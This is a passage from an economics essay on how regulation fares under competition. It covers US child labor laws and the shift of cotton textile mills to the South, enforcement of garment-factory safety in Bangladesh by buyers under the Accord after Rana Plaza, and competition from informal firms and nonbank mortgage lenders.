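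The lawyers doubted that child labor was cheaper. They thought it was enough that manufacturers sincerely believed it was and pressed that belief on state legislators.

Southern mills relied on children. They hired whole families from poor farms and put several members to work, as McHugh describes in *Child Labor in the Postbellum Southern Cotton Textile Industry*. A federal study in 1907–1908 found that half the spinners were under 14, according to NCpedia's *Child Labor*. Even the weak laws of the time had little effect. Documenting the American South's *Child labor* reports that three investigators for the National Child Labor Committee, a campaign group, visited 17 mills in the Carolinas and found violations at all of them. Mill owners replied that children had to learn to spin young, and that poor white families lived better in the mills than on worn-out land.

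The South took over much of the textile industry. By 1930 North Carolina and South Carolina each had more textile mills than Massachusetts, the leading state throughout the 19th century, according to the Osher Map Library's *Southern Cotton and the New England Textile Industry*. By 1937, 77% of the country's cotton-goods workers were in the South (Wu 2025, *Assault on the Low-Wage Economy*).

David Koistinen argues in *The Causes of Deindustrialization* that most New England mill owners never moved south, though people often describe the shift that way. Southerners founded, financed and ran most of the southern companies, which drove the northern ones out of business. So most of the northern mills failed, like the firms in Shleifer's account that refuse to hire children.

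### How much of the disadvantage came from children

Adults also earned less in the South. In 1937 the region employed 16% of American manufacturing workers but paid only 10% of the wages, so its average worker earned about 58% as much as the average worker elsewhere. Much of that gap existed because the South had more low-wage industries. Within cotton goods alone, Wu's figures imply that southern workers earned about 83% as much as workers elsewhere. If wages made up 30% of a northern mill's costs and southern workers were equally productive, this gap would put the mill at a disadvantage of about $5 per $100 of costs.

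Southern wages were already low before 1875, yet the region's textile industry made no sustained progress until about then. *Cheap Labor and Southern Textiles before 1880* attributes this to the quality of the workers mills could attract at those wages. Paying half the wage doesn't save a mill money if it needs twice as many workers to make the same cloth.

The timing also suggests that child labor was not the South's main advantage by the 1920s, when New England's mills began to shrink. Child labor was already in steep decline by then. *Child Labor in the United States* (Whaples 2005) reports that the share of children aged 10 to 15 who worked fell from 26.1% to 6.4% for boys and from 6.4% to 2.9% for girls between 1900 and 1930. If southern mills had won mainly by hiring children, they should have lost ground as child labor declined.

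A northern mill in the 1920s would therefore have had a cost disadvantage even if every southern mill had dismissed its child workers. A law against child labor could remove only part of that disadvantage.

### Attempts to end the competition

Suppose a southern mill could make $100 worth of cloth for $6 less than a northern one, saving $2 by hiring children and $4 by paying adults less. These amounts are invented to make the federal measures easier to compare.

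**The Keating-Owen Act of 1916.** Congress banned shipments across state lines from any factory that had employed children under 14 in the previous 30 days. The ban also applied if children of 14 or 15 had worked at night, for more than eight hours a day or for more than six days a week. The Act did not restrict a mill that sold all its cloth in its own state, but a large mill needed a wider market. The Act would have cut the northern mill's disadvantage from $6 to $4.

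The Keating-Owen Act, the federal child labor law passed in 1916, was in force for only nine months. A father whose two sons worked in a cotton mill in Charlotte, North Carolina, sued to stop it, and in June 1918 the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four. Justice William Day wrote for the majority that local laws often give one state an economic advantage over another. Supporters of the Act wanted it to even out those advantages, but Day argued that the Constitution did not give Congress a general power to do so.

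**The child labor tax of 1919.** Congress then imposed a 10% tax on the yearly profits of factories that broke similar age and hour limits. If a mill would earn $9 on $100 of cloth with adults alone and $11 with children, the tax would be $1.10, and the owner would still make 90 cents more by hiring children. If children added only 50 cents to the profit, the tax would be 95 cents, and the owner would do better to hire only adults. The tax would have worked best against mills that gained little from child labor. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922).

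In 1924 Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have let it regulate the work of anyone under 18, but too few states ratified it. Northern mills would not have benefited until Congress used the new power. Still, the amendment's failure is some evidence against the theory that the states were trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. States in that position should welcome a rule that binds all of them, yet Massachusetts rejected the amendment despite having a great deal to gain. Many opponents objected to federal power over families, regardless of the effect on the mills.

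**The industry codes of 1933–1935.** Under the National Industrial Recovery Act, industries drew up codes of minimum wages and maximum hours, which the government made binding. The cotton textile code banned workers under 16 and set the minimum weekly wage at $13 in the North and $12 in the South. In the example, the code would have removed the $2 advantage from child labor and some of the $4 advantage from lower adult wages, though the lower southern minimum let the South keep part of its wage advantage. The Supreme Court ended the codes in 1935.

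The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 combined the shipping ban of 1916 with the wage floors of the codes. It banned most factory work by children under 16 and set a single national minimum wage of 25 cents an hour, due to reach 40 cents by 1945. Textile mills had to pay at least 32.5 cents from October 1939. The northern mill's disadvantage would have shrunk by the $2 from child labor and by whatever southern mills had saved by paying adults less than the minimum. Whaples adds that the minimum wage made most children too expensive to hire.

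Most of the business community opposed the bill, along with many southern Democrats and parts of the labor movement, according to the *Fair Labor Standards Act* (2000). One Tennessee congressman called it "a tariff against southern goods." But Andrew Seltzer's dissertation, *Causes and consequences of American minimum wage legislation, 1911-1947*, found no split between North and South in the vote after allowing for other differences between constituencies. The legislator's ideology and the number of local workers earning less than the proposed minimum mattered most.

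In *United States v. Darby* (1941), a case about a Georgia lumber company, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Act and overruled *Hammer v. Dagenhart*. The country now had a lasting national legal minimum that states could exceed but not undercut.

### States passed laws despite the competition

Southern states raised their child labor standards, whereas a race to the bottom would have led northern states to lower theirs toward southern levels. Whaples counts 24 states with a minimum age for factory work in 1900, and 17 more adopted one by 1910. By 1918 every state had some law limiting child labor, and North Carolina banned factory work for children under 12.

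Competition may still have slowed reform in the states. North Carolina's age limit was two years below the one Congress had chosen, and the laws were often easy to evade. In 23 states officials had no formal way to establish a child's age, according to The Conversation's *Abolishing child labor took the specter of white slavery*, and many states let poor children work out of "necessity." Parents had reason to go along, since in families with working children, the children brought in an average of 23% of the income in 1917–1919.

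This looks more like regulatory chill than a race to the bottom. But the evidence for the chill comes largely from people with a stake in the outcome. Manufacturers wanted to avoid regulation, and the government's lawyers needed to persuade the Court that states couldn't act alone. Nobody knows how quickly the southern states would have acted if their mills had faced no competition.

### How much the laws reduced child labor

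If state child labor laws had no effect, they are weak evidence against a race to the bottom, since a legislature can safely pass a law that costs its mills nothing. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an occupation fell by more than 75% between 1880 and 1930. In *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, Moehling (1999) used the censuses of 1880, 1900 and 1910 to examine how much minimum ages for factory work contributed to the early part of that fall.

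She couldn't simply compare child labor before and after a law, because it was falling for other reasons too. Her method involved three comparisons, which an invented example can show:

1. A state bans factory work before the age of 14, and the share of 13-year-olds at work falls by 8 percentage points.
2. The share of 14-year-olds at work, whom the ban doesn't cover, falls by 5 points in the same state. That leaves 3 points that the ban might explain.
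3. In states without a ban, the share of 13-year-olds at work also falls by 2 points more than the share of 14-year-olds. That leaves only 1 point for the ban.

Moehling found that work among 13-year-olds fell in states that set the minimum working age at 14, but that it also fell in other states. She concluded that the age limits contributed little to the long decline in child labor.

Later studies have mostly found larger effects. Manacorda (2003), in *Child Labor and the Labor Supply of Other Household Members*, points out that Moehling's data stop in 1910, before states tightened their laws and enforced them better. Manacorda also notes that her estimates are stronger for the years after 1900. Lingwall (2014) lists three later studies that found the laws reduced child labor. One of them, by Sonja Fagernäs, found a bigger effect in states that registered births, where it was harder for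 parents and employers to lie about a child's age.

The strongest challenge is Feigenbaum and Russo's *The Effect of Child Labor Laws on Child Labor*. They used complete census records from 1880 to 1930, where earlier researchers had only samples, and found large effects. The laws had the most effect in the biggest cities and on children whose parents worked in manufacturing and textiles, and little effect on Black children.

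These results conflict less than they seem to, because most child labor was on farms. Whaples's figures imply that about 23% of all boys aged 10 to 15 did farm work in 1880 and about 5% in 1930. The share in other work fell from about 10% to under 2%. The drop in farm work therefore accounts for more than two thirds of the total decline among boys, and factory minimum-age laws did not cover farms. The laws could have kept many city children out of mills and still explained only a small part of the national trend.

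Economic historians usually give most of the credit to other changes:

- **Adult wages rose**, so more parents could afford to do without their children's pay.
- **Schooling became more valuable.** Employers wanted more skilled workers, and towns built high schools to train them. Laws that made children attend school helped as well. Lleras-Muney, in *Were Compulsory Attendance and Child Labor Laws Effective?*, found that one more required year raised the amount of schooling people got by about 5%.
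- **Machines replaced children** in many jobs, though technology had earlier done the opposite in cotton. Ring spinning, a simpler way of making thread, created many of the low-skill jobs that southern mills gave to children.

These changes may also explain why the laws passed. Like the German carmakers who supported stricter exhaust limits, employers who had already stopped hiring children had reason to support a ban. Whaples suggests that states where child labor was already falling may have been more likely to ban it. If so, the spread of these laws shows that states will adopt a standard once most of their firms can meet it cheaply, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would adopt one that was still expensive.

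### What the federal law changed in southern industry

Little child labor remained in factories by 1938, so the Fair Labor Standards Act affected southern industry mainly through its minimum wage. More than 63% of the manufacturing workers who earned less than 30 cents an hour in 1939 lived in the Southeast.

Seltzer compared two low-wage industries in *The Effects of the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938* (1997). Southern makers of seamless hosiery replaced or converted old machinery so that they needed fewer workers. Employment at Southern lumber companies fell relative to those in the North and West, though wartime orders helped prevent an absolute fall. Many of these Southern lumber companies avoided the minimum wage, either by breaking the law or by selling only within their own state, which exempted them.

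Employers could evade the Act with little risk. In its first year the government had 109 inspectors for about 250,000 workplaces and received 32,802 complaints. It seldom imposed the fines and prison terms that the Act allowed. A northern sawmill that paid the minimum wage could therefore still face a southern rival that paid less.

Wu found that manufacturing employment fell most in places where many workers had earned less than the new minimum. In many low-wage southern counties, the average wage jumped, but total pay fell because employers cut jobs by an even larger proportion. Anyone who looked only at the wages of people still employed would have missed these job losses. The congressman who called the law a tariff was partly right, because it protected northern firms from cheaper competition at the expense of some southern workers, who lost their jobs.

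### Loosening the rules above the floor

*Child labor*, a tracker from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favors stronger labor protections, listed 19 states that had relaxed their child labor laws between 2021 and September 2026, five of them in 2026. It also listed 19 that had strengthened their laws since 2021, and some states are on both lists. The institute defines a rollback broadly, and includes New Mexico and North Carolina for letting 18-year-olds serve or distribute alcohol, which few people would call child labor.

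Loosening a state's rules has a limited effect because employers covered by federal law must still follow any stricter federal rule. For example, federal law limits children under 16 to three hours of work on a school day and 18 hours a week while school is in session. A 2023 Iowa law let state agencies waive some restrictions on dangerous work, but they couldn't waive the federal ones.

States have more freedom where federal law sets no rule or a less strict one. Federal law doesn't limit working hours at 16 and 17, and in 2024 Indiana removed its own limits for those ages while Florida relaxed some of its limits. In 2026 Nebraska set a minimum wage of $13.50 for 14- and 15-year-olds, below its usual $15 but far above the federal $7.25. Federal rules are also looser for farms, and some employers fall outside federal law entirely. When West Virginia deleted its list of dangerous jobs closed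 to minors in 2026, young people working for those employers lost their protection.

Few of these changes seem to be driven by competition between states. The bills' supporters include associations of restaurants, grocers, hotels and home builders, whose members compete mostly with businesses nearby. A diner in Iowa doesn't lose customers to a diner in Florida that employs teenagers for longer hours. Its owner may want cheaper or more flexible workers. Interstate competition was a much more plausible motive for the cotton mills, which all sold in one national market.

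A legal floor also depends on the government that maintains it. *State lawmakers continued to weaken child labor protections in 2026* (2026) reports that federal investigators found 5,272 minors working illegally in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 1,393 in 2013. Some of that increase could reflect better detection. But several states have abolished the work permits that help inspectors find violations, and the Trump administration has proposed weakening the federal standards. In 2026, Oregon wrote the federal limits on minors' working hours into its own law as they stood on January 1, so those limits will still apply there if the federal government relaxes them.

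## Enforcement by buyers: Bangladesh's garment factories after Rana Plaza

Safety laws do little for workers where the government rarely inspects factories, but a factory's customers can sometimes inspect it instead. Under private enforcement, buyers, unions or industry bodies find and punish violators. One of the largest attempts began in Bangladesh in 2013, after the deadliest disaster in the clothing industry's history.

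Rana Plaza was a building near Dhaka that held several garment factories. On April 23, 2013, workers saw cracks in the walls and raised the alarm, but were assured the building was safe. The next day all eight floors collapsed. IndustriALL, a global federation of unions, puts the death toll at 1,134 in *Thirteen years on* (2026).

### An industry that rewarded unsafe factories

Most clothing brands own no factories. They order from suppliers, which may pass part of an order to a subcontractor, sometimes without telling the brand. Brands can change suppliers from one season to the next, which keeps markups thin, as in the two-firm example. Even a small safety cost can therefore take a large share of a factory's profit.

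Many brands already had codes of conduct and relied on auditors to check that factories followed them. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories in Rana Plaza under a voluntary European scheme, but they had not assessed whether the building was structurally sound. Even a good audit would have had a limited effect. Reports usually stayed confidential, so other buyers and the workers didn't see them. A brand that disliked a report could stop ordering from the factory, but then it had to find another supplier, and a less careful brand could place orders with the old one.

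### The terms of the Accord

Within weeks of the collapse, IndustriALL and another global federation, UNI, negotiated the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with about 40 brands. By July 2015 it had 220, according to the history in International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. Brands and unions agreed on successor versions in 2018, 2021 and 2023. The current one, International Accord's *Bangladesh Agreement on Health and Safety in the Textile and Garment Industry* (2023), works as follows:

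1. Each brand signs a contract with the unions, under Dutch law, and reports every factory in Bangladesh that cuts and sews its clothes, including subcontractors.
2. Engineers inspect those factories for structural, fire, electrical and boiler hazards. They work for the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), a nonprofit that took over from the Accord's own local staff in 2020. RMG stands for ready-made garments.
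3. The RSC's chief safety officer decides what each factory has to repair. The brands that buy from it must require it to finish on a fixed schedule, which the officer can extend if a delay is beyond the factory's control.
4. Anyone can read the inspection reports, and the safety officer publicly names factories that are too slow. The published list of suppliers doesn't show which brand uses which factory.
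5. A factory that refuses to cooperate receives a notice and then a warning. If it still refuses, the brands must stop buying from it. Every signatory has the same duty, so the factory loses all of them.

Under the agreement, workers also lose less by reporting a hazard. If a factory closes for repairs, it must keep paying its workers for up to six months. Workers can also refuse to enter a building they reasonably believe is unsafe without losing pay, a protection that nobody at Rana Plaza had on the morning of the collapse.

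The unions can take a brand to arbitration, and in 2016 they did so twice, accusing two brands of failing to make their suppliers complete repairs on time. Both cases ended in settlements, and one brand paid $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. Enforcement of the Accord isn't entirely private, because it still relies on courts to uphold an arbitrator's decision.

### Why it matters that all the buyers leave together

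Suppose a factory makes $500,000 a year in profit and could save $100,000 a year by skipping repairs. If a brand that buys a tenth of its output finds out and leaves, the factory loses about $50,000 a year in profit. Skipping the repairs is still profitable, even if the brand is certain to find out.

Now suppose that brands in the Accord buy 80% of the factory's output and they all leave. The factory loses $400,000, so skipping repairs pays only if the chance of exclusion is below 25% a year. In general, the factory does better to make the repairs when

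*p* × *q* × yearly profit > yearly saving,

where *p* is the chance that the signatories exclude it and *q* is the share of its profit that comes from them. In this example *p* × *q* has to be more than 20%. A factory that earns less than a fifth of its profit from signatories has no financial reason to make the repairs, however good the inspectors are. That is why the number of brands matters so much. Each new signatory raises *q* for its suppliers, while better inspection only raises *p*.

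A brand that drops a cheap, unsafe supplier on its own pays more for its shirts, and a rival can start buying from that supplier. The Accord also solves this problem, because it bars every signatory from buying there. The brands are in the position of the majority in Taylor's coordination game. But a brand outside the agreement can still buy from an excluded factory, probably at a discount that grows as more factories lose their other customers.

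### The Alliance

Walmart, Gap and several other North American companies declined to join the Accord. In July 2013 they set up a rival program, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which inspected factories and suspended those that failed to make repairs. Members had to stop buying from suspended factories. The two programs differed mainly in who could enforce the brands' own promises.

| | Ordinary audit | Alliance | Accord |
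|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The brand or a hired auditor | Brands | Brands and unions together |
| Are the findings public? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| What a factory loses by refusing repairs | At most one buyer | All Alliance members | All Accord signatories |
| Can unions take a brand to arbitration? | No | No | Yes |

The Alliance reported that its factories had completed more than 90% of their repairs, although no union could take its member brands to arbitration. This complicates IndustriALL's argument that binding agreements work where voluntary codes do not. Both programs excluded factories jointly, which may have mattered more to a factory owner than the unions' rights against brands. The programs also shared many factories, so the same repairs often counted for both. The unions' rights may have mattered more for keeping the Accord going, since the unions secured successor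 agreements to it, while the Alliance closed as planned at the end of 2018.

### What inspectors found and what factories repaired

On June 30, 2026, the program covered 1,773 factories, 1,680 of them active suppliers. RSC's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) lists 156,325 safety findings at those factories, and inspectors had verified repairs for 81% of them. The figure rises to 88% with repairs that factories had reported but nobody had yet checked. Nearly 40% of the findings came from later visits, so a single audit would have missed them, either because inspectors overlooked the hazard or because it didn't exist yet.

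The remaining 19% is nearly 30,000 hazards, or about 17 per factory, and some are serious. The RSC tracks some repairs separately because they are especially likely to save lives, such as clearing escape routes, installing fire alarms and strengthening the building's structure. Verified completion of these repairs ranged from 52% to 92%.

Boilers are the weakest area. The Accord didn't originally cover them, and in 2017 one exploded at a factory that supplied its members, killing more than ten people. By June 2026 inspectors had verified repairs for only 13% of boiler findings, although regular follow-up visits had begun just a year earlier. They dealt first with the 641 boilers that had critical defects. Factories had fixed 51% of these and shut down the rest, 36% temporarily and 13% permanently, so none was still in use with a critical defect.

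The overall percentage isn't a good measure of progress over time. In 2017 factories had fixed or reported fixing 81% of the hazards from their first inspections, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*. The similar figure nine years later also includes factories that joined later and hazards that inspectors found on return visits, and it counts only repairs they have verified, so it doesn't mean that work stopped.

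RSC's *Monthly Report September 2025* (2025) records 563 inspections at 379 factories that month. At that rate, the average factory would get a visit about every five months, so an owner can hardly expect to hide a missing fire door for years. But *p* in the formula is the chance of exclusion, and detection alone doesn't get a factory excluded. RSC's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* lists about 877 of 1,792 factories as behind schedule in late 2023, all of them still in the program. Brands can't drop nearly half the factories without losing much of their supply.

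An owner may therefore gain more by delaying than by refusing. A factory that borrows at 10% saves $40,000 in interest by putting off a $400,000 repair for a year, and it keeps all its customers. The program seems to have been much better at getting factories to start repairs than at getting them to finish on time.

### Repair costs and who paid

By a rough calculation, repairs could take most of a factory's profit for one year. International Accord (2026) reports that its 300 brands buy about $26 billion of goods a year from more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan, an average of a little under $13 million per factory. Assuming a profit of 4% of sales, an average factory would earn about $500,000 a year from those brands. A repair bill of $400,000 would take four fifths of that. Spread over four years, it would take a fifth of each year's profit, but less than 1% of sales.

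Smaller factories have a harder time, because the cost of an alarm system or a structural survey doesn't shrink in proportion to sales. A factory with a tenth of those sales would make a profit of about $50,000 a year. A $150,000 bill would take three years of that profit, so the owner might do better to close the factory, even if a loan were available.

The factory pays for repairs by default, but the agreement requires brands to negotiate terms that make the repairs financially feasible. A brand can offer a loan, a joint investment, better orders or a direct payment. A loan gives the factory more time but leaves it with the whole cost, while a direct payment moves the cost to the brand. One supplier quoted in International Accord's *Progress at Covered Factories in Bangladesh* received 75% of the cost of its fire system free and the rest as an interest-free loan from a buyer. That is a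 testimonial on the program's own website, and few factories are likely to have done so well.

Running the program costs brands very little. Each pays between $1,000 and $250,000 a year, depending partly on its revenue and the volume it buys. For a brand that buys $500 million of clothes a year, even the maximum is 0.05% of purchases. Manufacturers pay a growing share of the RSC's operating costs, from 30% in 2023 to 50% in 2025 and 2026.

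If all their competitors had the same costs, factories could recover them through higher prices, as the American concrete plants did. Competitors within Bangladesh partly share these costs, but a brand can also order its shirts from Vietnam or Cambodia, where the Accord has no program. The signatories promise a long-term relationship with Bangladesh, but the agreement sets no minimum for their orders, and it releases any brand that stops buying there altogether.

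### Effects on workers and on the industry

The most direct test of enforcement by buyers is a randomized trial that the economist Laura Boudreau ran with the Alliance, which helped fund the study, and its member brands. Bangladeshi law requires larger factories to have a safety committee of workers and managers, but many had one only on paper. Out of 84 supplier factories, a randomly chosen group went through a program that enforced the requirement, while the others waited. Random selection makes it unlikely that differences between the two groups come from better-run factories volunteering.

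Factories in the program complied better with the law, and their committees became more active. Physical safety improved slightly, mostly at factories with better management. Boudreau found no sign that the program reduced wages, employment or productivity. This is good evidence that buyers can enforce a law that the state neglects, at least when compliance is cheap. A committee takes some staff time, but a new staircase or sprinkler system costs far more, so the trial doesn't show how factories would cope with major repairs.

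*The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2023) studied garment workers across Bangladesh, using six rounds of the country's Labor Force Survey from before and after the collapse. An earlier version compared garment workers with a synthetic control group, a weighted mix of other industries that resembles the garment industry before the collapse. It found better working conditions and higher wages for women, but only in the short run.

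These results reflect the combined effect of everything that changed after Rana Plaza. The government raised the minimum wage in 2013, and brands became more reluctant to let suppliers subcontract to small factories. The survey also includes workers at factories that neither the Accord nor the Alliance inspected. So the study can show whether garment workers as a group ended up better off, but not how much of the change was due to buyers' enforcement.

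Brands' concern for their reputation can also work against the factories. *The effects of the Rana Plaza collapse on the sourcing choices of French importers* (Pamina Koenig and Sandra Poncet, 2022) compares importers that the public linked to the disaster with importers that it did not. The linked companies' clothing imports from Bangladesh fell relative to the others'. Shleifer expected protesters to have influence over companies with a famous brand, and these companies did react. But moving orders elsewhere protects a brand's reputation without repairing any buildings in Bangladesh, and workers there may lose their jobs. A contract that requires brands to help their suppliers make repairs pushes brands toward a more useful response.

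Grier, Mahmood and Powell, in *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, make the strongest case that the reforms slowed the industry's growth. They estimated how the industry would have developed without the Accord and the Alliance, and found that it actually grew more slowly than that. If they are right, some people missed out on factory jobs, and many of them probably had worse alternatives.

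The agreements may not be to blame for all of this. The higher minimum wage came in the same year, and Koenig and Poncet's result suggests that some buyers would have left because of the factory collapse itself. Fewer factories can also mean that brands moved their orders from small subcontractors to larger, safer plants, which was one aim of the reforms. That explains the lost jobs less well, unless the larger plants hired as many workers as the smaller ones lost. The industry was still worth $38 billion a year by November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Bangladesh garment-makers threaten to quit wage talks* (2026). Slower growth did harm the industry, but a simple reading of Shleifer's mechanism would predict ruin for a country whose factories took on a cost that foreign rivals avoided.

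### Factories and problems outside the agreement

The Accord covers a factory only if it supplies a brand that has signed. A factory that sews only for Bangladeshi shops or for foreign brands outside the agreement would lose no orders if it were barred from supplying signatories. Subcontractors that work for a signatory are supposed to be listed, but a supplier can subcontract work without telling the brand. Fabric mills and makers of home textiles take part only if a brand chooses to list them.

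In October 2025 a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in the Mirpur area of Dhaka killed at least 16 people trapped behind locked exits. As far as the Accord knew, no signatory had listed the premises, so its inspectors had no reason to visit. In September 2026 a gas explosion and fire at a textile company in Ashulia killed at least nine people, according to the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026). RSC engineers suspected that a spark from an electric supply line near the edge of the site had ignited the gas.

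The agreement does not cover pay either. In November 2026 garment workers demanded a minimum of 30,000 taka a month, up from 12,500, and the unrest closed 147 factories. A government-appointed board settled on 17,000 taka, or about $136 (Singsit 2026, *Bangladesh hikes garment minimum wage by 36%, falling short of demands*).

That increase could cost a factory much more than its safety repairs. Factories in the program have about 1,600 workers on average. If each got the extra 4,500 taka (about $36) a month, the factory would pay almost $700,000 more a year, compared with $100,000 a year for the repairs in the earlier example. This may help explain why brands agreed to a binding contract on safety but left wages to the government. Unlike the Accord, a minimum wage applies to factories whatever brand they sew for, but it doesn't protect them from cheaper factories abroad.

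The model has so far spread to one other country, Pakistan, which has had its own agreement since 2023. Inspectors had visited 351 factories there by March 2026. More than 100 brands signed the latest version, but IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026) reports that four others, including Hugo Boss and LPP, did not intend to sign. Those four can keep buying in Pakistan without the obligations their competitors have accepted.

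### Who controls the inspectors

Bangladeshi factory owners disliked having foreign brands and unions decide which factories could export, and they challenged the Accord in court. In May 2019 the country's Supreme Court let the Accord operate for another 281 days, after it reached an understanding with the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA), according to Apparel Resources, a trade publication. The RSC took over the inspections in June 2020. Its board has 18 members, six each from the brands, the unions and the manufacturers, as International Accord explains. The manufacturers, whose factories are being inspected, now also pay half the running costs.

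The RSC can't legally force a brand to stop buying from a factory that makes no progress, as the Bangladeshi newspaper The Daily Star has pointed out. A separate contract between brands and unions obliges brands to do that. Campaigners pressed the brands and unions to keep brands legally liable when they replaced the old agreement in 2021, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Campaigners and labour activists celebrate new Accord on health & safety* (2021) reports that the new agreement does so.

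Factory owners could do little to resist safety inspections, but they seem to have had more success in limiting what else the RSC covers. In November 2025 the RSC planned to expand its handling of workers' complaints beyond safety to matters such as unpaid wages and severance. The BGMEA told its members not to answer any requests about such complaints, according to The Financial Express' *BGMEA, RSC at odds over expansion* (2025). By February 2026 the expansion was on hold, and the RSC's board had approved a slower plan that would start with selected factories and brands.

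### The agreement's expiry

The Bangladesh agreement, which contains brands' detailed duties in that country, expires on December 31, 2026, and has no renewal clause. The International Accord, the broader framework that brands also sign, renews automatically for three years, but it sets out general principles. The Pakistan agreement also renews automatically for three years and will run until the end of 2029, according to the International Accord's *Brands and Trade Unions Extend Pakistan Accord for Continued Worker Safety Improvements* (2026).

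In April 2026 brands and unions were preparing to negotiate a renewal. IndustriALL wanted wider coverage and a broader complaints system, and worried that brands would use the talks to weaken the agreement. By early December the two sides had not announced a new agreement, so its terms remained unknown. They also ran short of time in 2021 and extended the old commitments by three months to finish negotiating, as FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord extended by three months* reports.

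If the agreement lapsed, the RSC could keep inspecting factories, but brands would no longer have the same contractual duty to drop factories that refuse repairs. In the formula, *p* would fall even if inspectors found as many hazards. Factories that have already strengthened their buildings would keep most of the benefit, since removing a steel column saves no money. Fire safety improvements could be lost more easily, because alarms need maintenance and a manager can lock a fire exit again in seconds.

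## Law-abiding firms against rivals the law does not reach

A Bangladeshi factory that loses its Accord customers can still sew shirts for brands that never signed the agreement. Most markets have no such agreement, so law-abiding firms compete with rivals that break the law or aren't covered by it. Some do well anyway because they have a compensating advantage, which makes their product cheaper or more attractive by enough to offset the extra cost of obeying the law.

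Whether a firm has a financial reason to keep complying depends on where that advantage comes from. Suppose a clean tannery outsells a polluting one because banks lend cheaply to tanneries with an environmental permit. If the owner switched off her treatment plant, she would lose the cheap credit, so she has a reason to keep it running. But if she outsells her rival only because she is a better tanner, she would make even more money by polluting.

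### Registered and informal firms in poor countries

Informal firms don't register with the government, and they avoid most taxes and regulations. They account for 30% to 40% of economic activity in the poorest countries, according to *Informality and Development* (La Porta and Shleifer, 2014). Owners of informal firms told surveyors that firms like theirs evade about 75% of their taxes. Savings that large could make it easy for them to undercut registered firms.

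Informal firms mostly can't compete with registered ones because they are so unproductive. On average, they add only 20% as much value per employee, ranging from 1% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to 70% in Cape Verde. Size explains only part of the gap. Informal firms have four employees on average and registered firms have 126, but even compared with small registered firms, the median figure is 21%.

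Informal firms' low wages don't make up for their low productivity. Suppose a worker in a small registered workshop adds $100 of value a day and earns $40. Informal firms pay about half as much as small registered ones, so an informal worker would earn $20 while adding about $21. The informal owner would keep about 5% of the value added, and the registered owner would keep 60% before tax. Taxes and regulations would have to cost the registered owner about $55 a day per worker before the informal owner kept the larger share. The $40 wage is invented, but the gap is wide enough that the conclusion would hold even if the true wage were quite different.

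Formal and informal firms also serve different customers. La Porta and Shleifer visited furniture workshops in Kenya and Madagascar that turned good hardwood into very crude furniture for poor households. Only 2% of informal firms sell to large firms.

Registered firms seem to be more productive because of their managers rather than their legal status. About 76% of registered firms have a manager with a college degree, compared with 7% of informal firms. In an earlier paper, *The Unofficial Economy and Economic Development* (2008), La Porta and Shleifer argued that registered firms use more capital, find different customers and borrow more from outside because their managers are better educated. Hardly any of the registered firms had ever operated informally, so few of them can have become productive by registering.

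Two experiments that La Porta and Shleifer describe also suggest that most informal owners aren't in a position to benefit from legal status. In the Brazilian city of Belo Horizonte, offering firms free registration and a year's use of an accountant did not lead more of them to register, while a visit from an inspector raised the chance by 21 to 27 percentage points. In Sri Lanka, about half of eligible firms registered when researchers offered them two months' profit. The firms that registered went on to earn more, but largely because a few of them grew a lot. Legal status may well help a capable owner get a loan or a big customer.

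Causation may also run from productivity to compliance. A factory with 126 employees can't hide from the tax office the way a workshop with four can, so a firm that grows has to start obeying the law whether or not doing so benefits it.

These averages may hide some real competition. Gabriel Ulyssea (2018) classified about two fifths of informal firms in Brazil as productive enough to survive if they registered, but more profitable if they didn't. Such firms are more serious rivals to a registered firm than a crude furniture workshop is.

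### Banks and nonbank mortgage lenders

Mortgage lending became much harder for American banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators watched them more closely and made them fund themselves with more of their owners' money, called capital, and less borrowed money. Nonbank lenders, sometimes called shadow banks, make mortgages without taking deposits, so most of the new rules didn't apply to them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that they generally have no federal regulator overseeing their financial soundness.

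Nonbanks' share of new mortgages rose from about 30% in 2007 to about 50% in 2015. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018), Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru investigated why by comparing places where local banks were more and less exposed to new rules and to lawsuits over old mortgages. Banks cut back mortgage lending most where they were most exposed, and nonbanks filled part of the gap.

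They then used a model of the market to attribute about 60% of the growth to regulation and 30% to technology, or about 12 and 6 of the 20 percentage points of market share that moved. The split depends on the model's assumptions, and some of what they counted as regulatory burden came from banks' past lending. The technology also favored the unconstrained lenders. Online lenders charged slightly more than other nonbanks, so customers seem to have been paying for convenience.

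Regulation also gave banks a compensating advantage. The government insures their deposits, which gives them a cheap and stable source of money, and supervises them in return. But cheap deposits matter most to a lender that keeps its loans. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022) found that nonbanks replace banks in loans that lenders can easily sell, but are limited where the lender has to hold the loan. Lenders sell most ordinary mortgages in a market supported by government-backed institutions, so a nonbank needs money for only a few weeks per loan, and it often borrows it from a bank.

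Nonbanks have kept most of the mortgage market share they gained. Ivey (2025), in *Large Lenders, Nonbanks Increase Market Share in 1Q*, put their share at 65.2% in 2024 and 66.4% in early 2025. MBA NewsLink's *The Mortgage Market Is Growing. Don’t Confuse That with Recovery* gives a lower figure for independent mortgage banks, 57.8% in 2025, up from 55.9%. Tomo's *Nonbank Lenders Originate Two-Thirds of All U.S. Mortgages. Here’s Why* cites a count in which mortgage companies' share of home-purchase loans fell from 66.1% in 2024 to 64.2% in 2025, with banks making 30.1% of those loans. The counts use different definitions, but banks now have a minority share in all of them.

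Banks survived this easily because they had other business, but the rule meant to make mortgage lenders safer now covers a smaller share of mortgage lending.

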